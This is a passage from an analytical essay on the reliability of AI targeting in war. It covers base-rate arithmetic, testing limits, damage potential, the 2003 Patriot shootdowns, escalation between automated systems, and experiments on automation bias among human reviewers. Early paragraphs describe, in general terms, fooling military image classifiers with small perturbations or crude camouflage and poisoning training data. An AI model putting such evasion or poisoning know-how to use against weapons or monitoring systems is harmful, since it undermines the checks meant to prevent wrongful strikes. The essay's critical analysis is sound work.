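An enemy who knows roughly how a classifier works can exploit its weaknesses instead of hiding. Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can alter a network's label without a person noticing anything wrong. Each change shifts the network's totals slightly in the same direction, and together the shifts are large enough to change the label. Crude changes can work too. In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers. A person can still recognise such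 a plane in a satellite photograph, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have difficulty doing so.

In data poisoning, someone adds false examples or wrong labels to the training data before the weapon is in use, and the model learns a wrong association. The model may still pass its tests, particularly if the test images come from the same collection or the error appears only in rare circumstances. There is no well-known public case of an enemy doing this to a weapon in war, so its practical importance is hard to judge. Maven's volunteer labellers showed that bad labels can enter a military collection without enemy interference. Armies also collect much of their data by watching the other side. American officials told Manson that they film Chinese forces all the time to get training data, and this gives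 China some influence over what the software learns.

### The 10,000 vehicles in worse conditions

As before, 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are military. Suppose bad weather and camouflage cut the share of military vehicles detected from 95% to 60%, and unfamiliar surroundings raise the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to 5%. The system then flags 60 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so only 11% of the vehicles it flags are military. The middle rows below change one rate at a time.

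| Conditions | Real targets flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Lower detection only | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| More false flags only | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Both | 60 | 495 | 11% |

The rise from 2% to 5% in the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for targets does more damage than the loss of a third of the detections, because civilian vehicles outnumber targets 99 to one. A headline figure such as Maven's 60% does not include this error rate, which matters most to people on the road.

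A second independent sensor helps less in war than under test conditions, where it raised the share of flagged vehicles that were real targets to about 96%. If both sensors have the worse error rates, both flag 36 targets and about 25 civilian vehicles, and the share falls to 59%. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes the sensors err independently, and fog or an unfamiliar landscape is likely to affect two cameras at once. A thermal sensor paired with an ordinary camera should do better against paint.

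American planners expect to tolerate more recognition errors at sea than in a city, Manson says in the podcast with Bateman. They assume that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared battle zone, so nearly everything still there would be hostile. If the civilian ships have in fact left, the base rate of hostile objects is higher, and a larger share of the system's flags will be correct. For example, if half of 10,000 objects were hostile, even the degraded system would flag 3,000 of them and 250 that were not hostile, so 92% of its flags would be right.

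### What hit rates measure

Ukraine has put AI guidance into thousands of drones, Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone locks onto its image and can keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the connection. One pilot said that without this guidance he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

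Published hit rates are mostly forecasts or manufacturers' claims. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most small piloted attack drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, or as little as 10% with new pilots, and that jamming was the main cause of misses. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80% with AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor. EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* reports a claim by the makers of the TFL-1 guidance system that it makes strikes two to four times as effective. A fourfold gain is possible only for drones that previously hit no more than a quarter of the time. The manufacturer TAF Drones told customers that its module tracks stationary targets from up to 500 metres away and is accurate to within a metre, Kyiv Post reports.

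These claims may well be true, since guidance that survives jamming solves the problem behind most of the misses. But they concern steering rather than recognition, so a drone that flies accurately into a farmer's tractor counts as a hit. Tracking can also fail after the system has selected the right target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

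### What retraining can fix

Defenders of military AI reply that a model that fails in its first snowfall can improve with retraining, and the war in Ukraine is good evidence for this. When Maven's algorithms failed in 2022, American forces gathered more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the software, sometimes overnight. Detection scores began to recover. By May the Americans were regularly passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day.

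Ukrainian companies now design for quick changes. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that they train small models on small datasets instead of building one large model for everything. The US Army wants soldiers to be able to adjust models in the field, according to its article *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

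Retraining works best against distribution shift from weather and terrain, because they don't adapt to the retrained model. It also relieves a shortage of data once the fighting has produced some. It can't help with the first encounter, and Manson notes that commanders most want AI's speed in the opening days of a war. Against camouflage, retraining helps only until the enemy changes the design. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of new images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A swirling design had already appeared by June. Retraining is weakest against poisoned data, because a team that rushes new images into a model overnight has less time to check where they came from.

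### Why testing is slow and expensive

A military could try to settle the question by testing, but showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. For small *p*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e* to the power of −*np*, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if there is one failure.

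To show that the vehicle system had reached the one-in-two-thousand false-flag rate mentioned earlier, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a single false flag. Running that many stored images through a classifier is easy, but collecting images that represent a future battlefield is much harder. Frames from one sunny afternoon, for example, don't count as independent trials. Flying a complete weapon 6,000 times would cost far more than testing the classifier on images.

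The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and ten kinds of camouflage make 200 combinations, so running 3,000 trials of each would take 600,000 trials. Testers can reduce this number by assuming that similar conditions give similar results, but such an assumption failed badly in the Philippines. They also have to test for mistakes that nobody would expect of a person. According to IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, militaries must now test explicitly for many failures that they used to rely on people's training and common sense to prevent.

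A model retrained overnight has different weights from the one that passed 3,000 trials the month before, and may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Engineers can rerun the old test images in minutes, but those images don't show the new conditions that made the retraining necessary.

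## What changes when a prediction can fire a weapon

Testing always leaves some errors undiscovered, so the harm also depends on how long a weapon can keep making them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines "damage potential" as the amount of harm a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. Scharre, who had earlier helped set Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and examines what happens when it doesn't. His term "operational risk" covers both the chance of such a failure and the resulting damage.

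A simple multiplication captures the idea:

wrong attacks = share of attacks that are wrong × attacks per hour × hours until stopped

If 5% of attacks are wrong and a group of weapons makes 120 attacks an hour for two hours, that is 0.05 × 120 × 2 = 12 wrong attacks. Software that got 1% wrong would reduce this to 2.4. Stopping the original weapons after five minutes would reduce it to 0.5.

The first term can be much larger than the error rate a manufacturer advertises. In the 10,000-vehicle example, 68% of the flags were wrong. Weapons that fired on every flag at the same pace would make about 163 wrong attacks out of 240. In decision support, an operator who notices the first mistake can refuse the second shot, but without an operator the attacks may continue until the ammunition runs out.

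Scharre compares four weapons for destroying enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical, which could all use the same sensor and targeting software. If a fault made that software mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the damage would depend on the weapon. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot already suspects is there, so it endangers a friendly radar only if one lies in its narrow view. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but operators may be unable to recall any others already in the air. A reusable drone that needed approval before each shot could do only about as much damage as the HARM. Without the approval step, the same drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and fire all its missiles at the wrong radars.

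### Errors that every copy shares

An average such as 12 wrong attacks doesn't show whether the errors happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose 200 weapons each make one attack, with a 2% chance of hitting the wrong target. If the errors are independent, there will be an average of 4 wrong attacks, and the chance of 10 or more is under 1%.

Now suppose all 200 attacks use the same software, which fails completely in one unusual kind of haze, and the chance of that haze on the day is 2%. The average number of attacks that go wrong is still 4 (2% of 200), but all 200 go wrong on two days out of 100 and none do on the other 98.

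Real weapons fall between these extremes, though failures close to the second kind occur. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line on their way to a Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Every aircraft ran the same software, and no test had included the crossing.

Being able to halt the weapons helps more when they share a flaw, because the first wrong attack then means that the rest will be wrong too. If errors are independent, one wrong attack is no reason to expect another, and halting the weapons mostly prevents good attacks. In the haze example, a commander who could halt the attacks after the first five would cut the average number of wrong attacks from 4 to 0.1. This only works if someone is getting reports of what the weapons hit and the attacks come one after another, rather than all 200 in the same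 minute.

Scharre argues that people are less prone to mass failure because they differ, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. That is generally right, but training can make people more alike. The US Army taught its Patriot crews to trust their system, which gave them a shared error.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses radar to track objects in the sky and software to label each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The software used in 2003 applied written criteria rather than learning from examples, but its labels were still predictions in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

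Britain's Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.

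The Patriot then sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. An unencrypted signal could have served as a backup, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was flying. They had about a minute to decide, and according to FlightGlobal they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

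Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi and fired on it, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping the launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look and made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know that the batteries under him were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush, and the first available launcher fired.

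The missile carried its own seeker for the last part of the flight. According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile to find, so the seeker locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot. Scharre notes that Army investigators never settled why it hit that aircraft.

The Patriots did their main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Adding the two shootdowns gives 11 engagements, of which 18% hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts the figure at 3 in 12 because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot didn't fire.)

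This is the base-rate problem again. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Even at that low rate, almost one engagement in five was a mistake, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of chances for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft.

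### Normal accidents and known faults

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults in unrelated parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next with little time or slack to step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents". His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A string of faults and automatic responses occurred in the first 13 seconds, and the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open.

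The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory closely. Interference between radars, a standby rule, a mode setting and a missile with its own seeker were each harmless alone. Commanders had added the standby rule to make the system safer, but it contributed to the accident. The system was also tightly coupled, since the order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

*Machine Failing* argues that the Tornado case fits much less well, because people already knew about most of the faults. The identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises. Testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in crew training. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed such a familiar weakness. *Machine Failing* blames the way armed forces buy software, in which contractors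 settle the design early and soldiers try it only at the end, when changes are difficult and expensive.

Hawley traces the trouble further back, to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode in Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. As with the classifiers that failed in the Philippines, the software was used in an environment it wasn't built for, though no machine learning was involved. Hawley had described the dangers of this kind of automation in a 1992 paper, and an investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

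Better engineering can address known faults, but nobody can list in advance the combinations of failures that cause the accidents Perrow describes, which is a reason to limit the damage such accidents can do. Calling them "inevitable" may still be too strong. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same rigour to every autonomous weapon. Hawley says that Patriot units still didn't meet such a standard in 2017.

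People failed to prevent either shootdown, but they did prevent a third. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Scharre argues that a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown were likely to recur. The F-16 incident supports his argument. But the restriction was risky, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more came.

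### Opposing systems that react to each other

In the Patriot cases only one side's software was at fault. If both sides automate, each side's software also reacts to the other's errors. For example, two navies might have armed drones in the same strait during a crisis. One drone's software mislabels a routine radar sweep as preparation for an attack, so the drone jams the radar. The opposing software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the drone. The remaining drones, which have standing orders to defend the group, fire at the launcher. Only the first label is wrong, and every later step follows a rule that an officer approved.

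Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many new attacks each attack provokes. If the average is 0.5, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or two attacks. If the average is 1.2, the first attack and ten rounds of replies come to about 32 attacks. If each round takes ten seconds, those ten rounds take less than two minutes, and a commander may need longer than that to find out that anything has happened.

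This argument rests on analogy, not on any observed exchange between weapons. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the official account that Scharre summarises, one trading program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken hours, and high-speed programs reacting to it drove prices down. Other researchers dispute parts of this, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators turned to "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that war has no outside authority that can call a similar halt.

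The analogy with trading programs is also imperfect because those programs can place orders in a fraction of a second, while missiles and drones take time to reach their targets and are limited in number. The nearest historical case is a false alarm in 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds led a Soviet warning system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction.

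*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mainly with nuclear weapons, says there is too little evidence for an empirical assessment and sets out arguments on both sides. Fast conventional warfare could push governments towards riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning. But leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work, so they have good reasons not to automate the most dangerous steps. The second argument is more convincing for nuclear forces than for drones, because a navy that expects the enemy to jam its radio links has an obvious reason to let its drones defend themselves.

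Autonomous weapons could also start a fight without misidentifying a target. Scharre notes that a Harpy cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone, however, can patrol before any fighting begins. If it correctly identifies an enemy warship and attacks, the prediction is right, but the drone's operators have in effect left the decision to start the war to software.

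### Last-mile guidance, air defence and wide-area search

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. It distinguishes weapons with "last mile" targeting, in which a drone that has limited autonomy or has lost its connection finishes an attack, from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. Air defence is worth separating from the second group because it usually protects a fixed place or a ship. These three kinds of weapon expose people to very different amounts of error.

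| | What a person chooses | What remains for the software | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-mile guidance | one object on a screen | seconds of flight towards it | thousands of Ukrainian drones |
| Supervised air defence | when to switch on automatic fire | attacks on incoming objects around a base, ship or vehicle | at least 30 countries by 2016 |
| Wide-area search | a region and a class of target | up to hours of searching | Harpy; reportedly the Russian V2U |

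Last-mile guidance is the most limited. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover the 500-metre tracking range of TAF Drones' module in 18 seconds. If tracking fails, one warhead misses, landing near the target a pilot chose. A fault shared by thousands of these drones could waste many of them, but a pilot would still have to launch each attack. These limits don't prevent a wrong hit if the pilot picked the wrong vehicle.

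Air-defence systems can do more damage because they can fire fast, but several constraints limit that damage. According to Scharre, the automatic modes in use in 2016 defended places or vehicles with people in them, attacked objects rather than people, and left operators close enough to switch the system off by hand. American bases use a gun system called C-RAM against rockets and mortar shells. Its software sets no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, and an operator still confirms each target.

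Weapons that search wide areas are the most likely to attack the wrong object, because they pass over more things they could mistake for a target. A single-use drone attacks the first object its software flags. With the classifier and traffic from the 10,000-vehicle example, that object would be civilian about two times in three. Unlike a drone that searches roads for lorries, the Harpy avoids much of this problem because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar.

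Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, although he classed the Harpy as one. That is no longer true if the Ukrainian account of the V2U is right. But the account comes from the side the drone attacks, and outsiders can't easily check it because, as Wood and colleagues note, armed forces keep much of this technology secret. The Hornets may not count as autonomous, since people reportedly authorise their strikes. The public record shows that last-mile guidance and supervised air defence are widely used and that wide-area search against radars goes back decades, but it contains much less evidence of wide-area search against vehicles or people.

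Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, where there is little clutter. He does not think they will work in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His point about ground combat is persuasive, but he is too optimistic about the sky, which he calls structured and predictable. The airspace over Iraq in 2003 was full of friendly aircraft on planned routes, and a Patriot missile hit a Tornado jet that was following the published speed and height procedures.

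### Whether machines would make fewer errors than soldiers

Ramos's story also supports the other side. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Several highly trained people looking at the same ridge had made the same mistake.

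Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and if an uncrewed drone holds its fire, only the drone is at risk. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2015 article, which Scharre cites, that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would be premature. Scharre accepts much of this, granting that machines may outperform people under normal conditions, that soldiers sometimes commit deliberate atrocities, and that guided weapons have already reduced civilian deaths. Ramos also thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but he objects to letting the machine decide alone.

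The claim is plausible, and in some settings it is probably true already. No gunner could aim at a falling mortar shell as well as C-RAM does. The evidence for harder cases is mostly anecdotal and mixed. The Maven software detected the shepherd much faster than the analyst did. But over Serbia in April 1999, an American crew was using a missile's camera to steer it towards the coordinates of a supposed radar. Seconds before impact, the crew saw what looked like a church steeple and turned the missile into an empty field. A weapon guided only by the coordinates would have hit the church.

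A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same scenes and the same time to decide. The soldiers would need to be as tired as soldiers in combat usually are, because rested volunteers at a desk would perform better. Testers would count wrong attacks, missed targets and attacks rightly called off, since software can easily avoid wrong attacks by rarely firing. They should also test soldiers assisted by the software, because software that outperforms an exhausted platoon leader with a rifle scope may still do worse than the same leader using the software.

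Such a trial would have to be large. If soldiers got 2% of attacks wrong and software got 1% wrong, testers would need about 2,300 attacks by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Even then, the average error rate could mislead. If the software's 1% error rate came from a single shared flaw that had a 1% chance of appearing on any day, a one-day trial would produce no errors 99 times out of 100. Repeating the same scenes would not reveal the flaw, so testers would have to vary the weather, the terrain and the enemy's tricks. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for this testing. Scharre quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the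 lower ones from managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

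## Whether human review catches the errors

Anduril's chief executive and the spokesman for Ukraine's Brave1 have both given the assurance that a person makes the final decision on a strike. How much this is worth depends on how many of the software's errors that person catches. Suppose software nominates *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones. Then:

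errors that remain = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

If a system nominates 1,000 targets, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 wrong targets still pass review (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50).

### Speed, volume and shared sources

The software that makes the errors also raises *N*, the number of nominations. If a headquarters can nominate 4,000 targets in the time it once took to nominate 1,000, the same error and catch rates leave 200 wrong targets instead of 50. To get back to 50, reviewers would have to catch 87.5% of the errors. Ten reviewers working an eight-hour shift would have only 72 seconds for each of the 4,000 nominations, down from 4.8 minutes for each of 1,000.

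In 72 seconds a reviewer can check that a picture shows a lorry. Watching the lorry for an hour or asking another unit about it takes longer, and these slower checks are the ones most likely to turn up something the software didn't know. Commanders buy such systems for their speed. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

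More time doesn't help if reviewers consult the same wrong source as the machine. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, software that uses the database will nominate the school as a target, and a reviewer who looks it up there will agree. Outdated data was also the likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab. Let *s* be the share of errors that come from sources the reviewers also rely on, and *d*₀ the share of the remaining errors that they catch. The share of all errors they catch is then *d* = (1 − *s*) × *d*₀. If *s* is 80% and *d*₀ is 50%, reviewers catch 10 of the 100 wrong nominations. Even if they caught all the errors that don't come from shared sources, 80 would remain. As *s* approaches 100%, *d* approaches zero, however careful the reviewers are.

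Reviewers can also reject real targets. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct nominations, they lose 45 real targets while removing 50 wrong ones.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer makes the first kind by approving a strike on a mislabelled lorry, and the second by overlooking an ambulance because the software didn't mark it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

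Better software can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that someone who has just approved 200 correct nominations has little cause to check the next one closely. If an upgrade cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers relaxed and caught 20% of the errors instead of 60%, they would still miss 40 wrong nominations in every 1,000.

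Those catch rates are invented, and the upgrade would be worthwhile if the drop were smaller. Medical evidence suggests that advice can help a great deal overall. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of prescribing mistakes. People missed mistakes when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but correct alerts greatly reduced the number of mistakes. Task complexity and interruptions had no effect on automation bias, although the experimenters expected one, so busy conditions may not always lower *d*.

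Organisations can also teach people to trust or doubt a machine. The US Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default and trained them with rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. The US Navy, which has a similar air-defence system called Aegis, assigns several sailors to identify each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

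### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on these biases. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from what the survey called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

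People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. When the adviser was extensively tested, people changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI.

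The AI's advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also did little better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds when chance would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. Background in AI seemed to help people choose which advice to take. Among participants who did badly in practice, only about half of the changes prompted by AI improved the answer for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

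The experiment also offers some evidence on speed. In the harder rounds, people had seven seconds instead of ten and saw less of the aircraft. They changed their answers three to four percentage points more often, but some of this small effect may come from the hidden features rather than the shorter time.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

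| | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

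The fourth row measures automation bias best because it covers only cases in which people received wrong advice. It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets' rate was about ten percentage points lower than the public's, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) do not overlap. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public.

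The 8.3% counts only cadets who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It leaves out those who misidentified the aircraft at first and then got the same wrong answer from the AI, so it does not mean that cadets catch 92% of a machine's errors. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, about 69% (77% minus 8.3%) ended up with the right answer despite wrong advice. For the public, the figure is about 34%. At these rates, with 100 errors among 1,000 nominations, cadets would miss about 31 and the public about 66. These are rough estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing.

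Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the count seems to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

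The experiment also does not show why the cadets did better. Military training is one possible reason, and the cadets knew far more about AI than the public did. But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a tiny course bonus, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

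All the participants were students or members of the public answering a survey, which took the cadets about 12 minutes, and nobody was in danger. The survey could not detect errors of omission. It also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, whereas someone reviewing a nominated target already knows what the software concluded. Forming an opinion first may make people less likely to defer to the advice, so real reviewers could do worse than the participants did.

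### When people cannot check the evidence

People deferred much more in an experiment that gave them no way to check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

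When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3% and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A human appearance made little difference, since people still reversed 65.1% of their answers when the machine gave its opinion in a text box. People who changed their answers had been about 17 percentage points less confident in them at first than people who kept them.

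Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military target identification, and participants did not have to be soldiers. But the task does resemble one common situation, in which a reviewer sees a label but not the evidence behind it. In the easier rounds of the aircraft survey, people could compare the picture with a guide, and far fewer of them followed wrong advice. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but both are consistent with *d* depending heavily on access to independent evidence.

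Expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, either. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, even though they were trained to read heart tracings and could check the tracing themselves. If reviewers caught 75% of errors (*d* = 75%), 25 of every 100 would remain.

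Advice can also change how people value outcomes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

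This dilemma had no right answer, so the cadets' changes were not errors, and some cadets may simply have reconsidered. But an officer who relies on the same system to identify a target and to recommend whether to strike it may not judge either question independently.

### Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983, Petrov rightly dismissed a Soviet warning system's report of five American missiles, drawing on knowledge that nobody had built into the system.

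Petrov's doubt also made statistical sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. Even if the system detects every real attack, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. An attack with just five missiles was even less likely. Petrov also had a single alarm to assess rather than a queue of a thousand.

Five years later, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes trusted their expectations over correct data and shot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal and reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator hadn't adjusted his equipment to follow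 the airliner.

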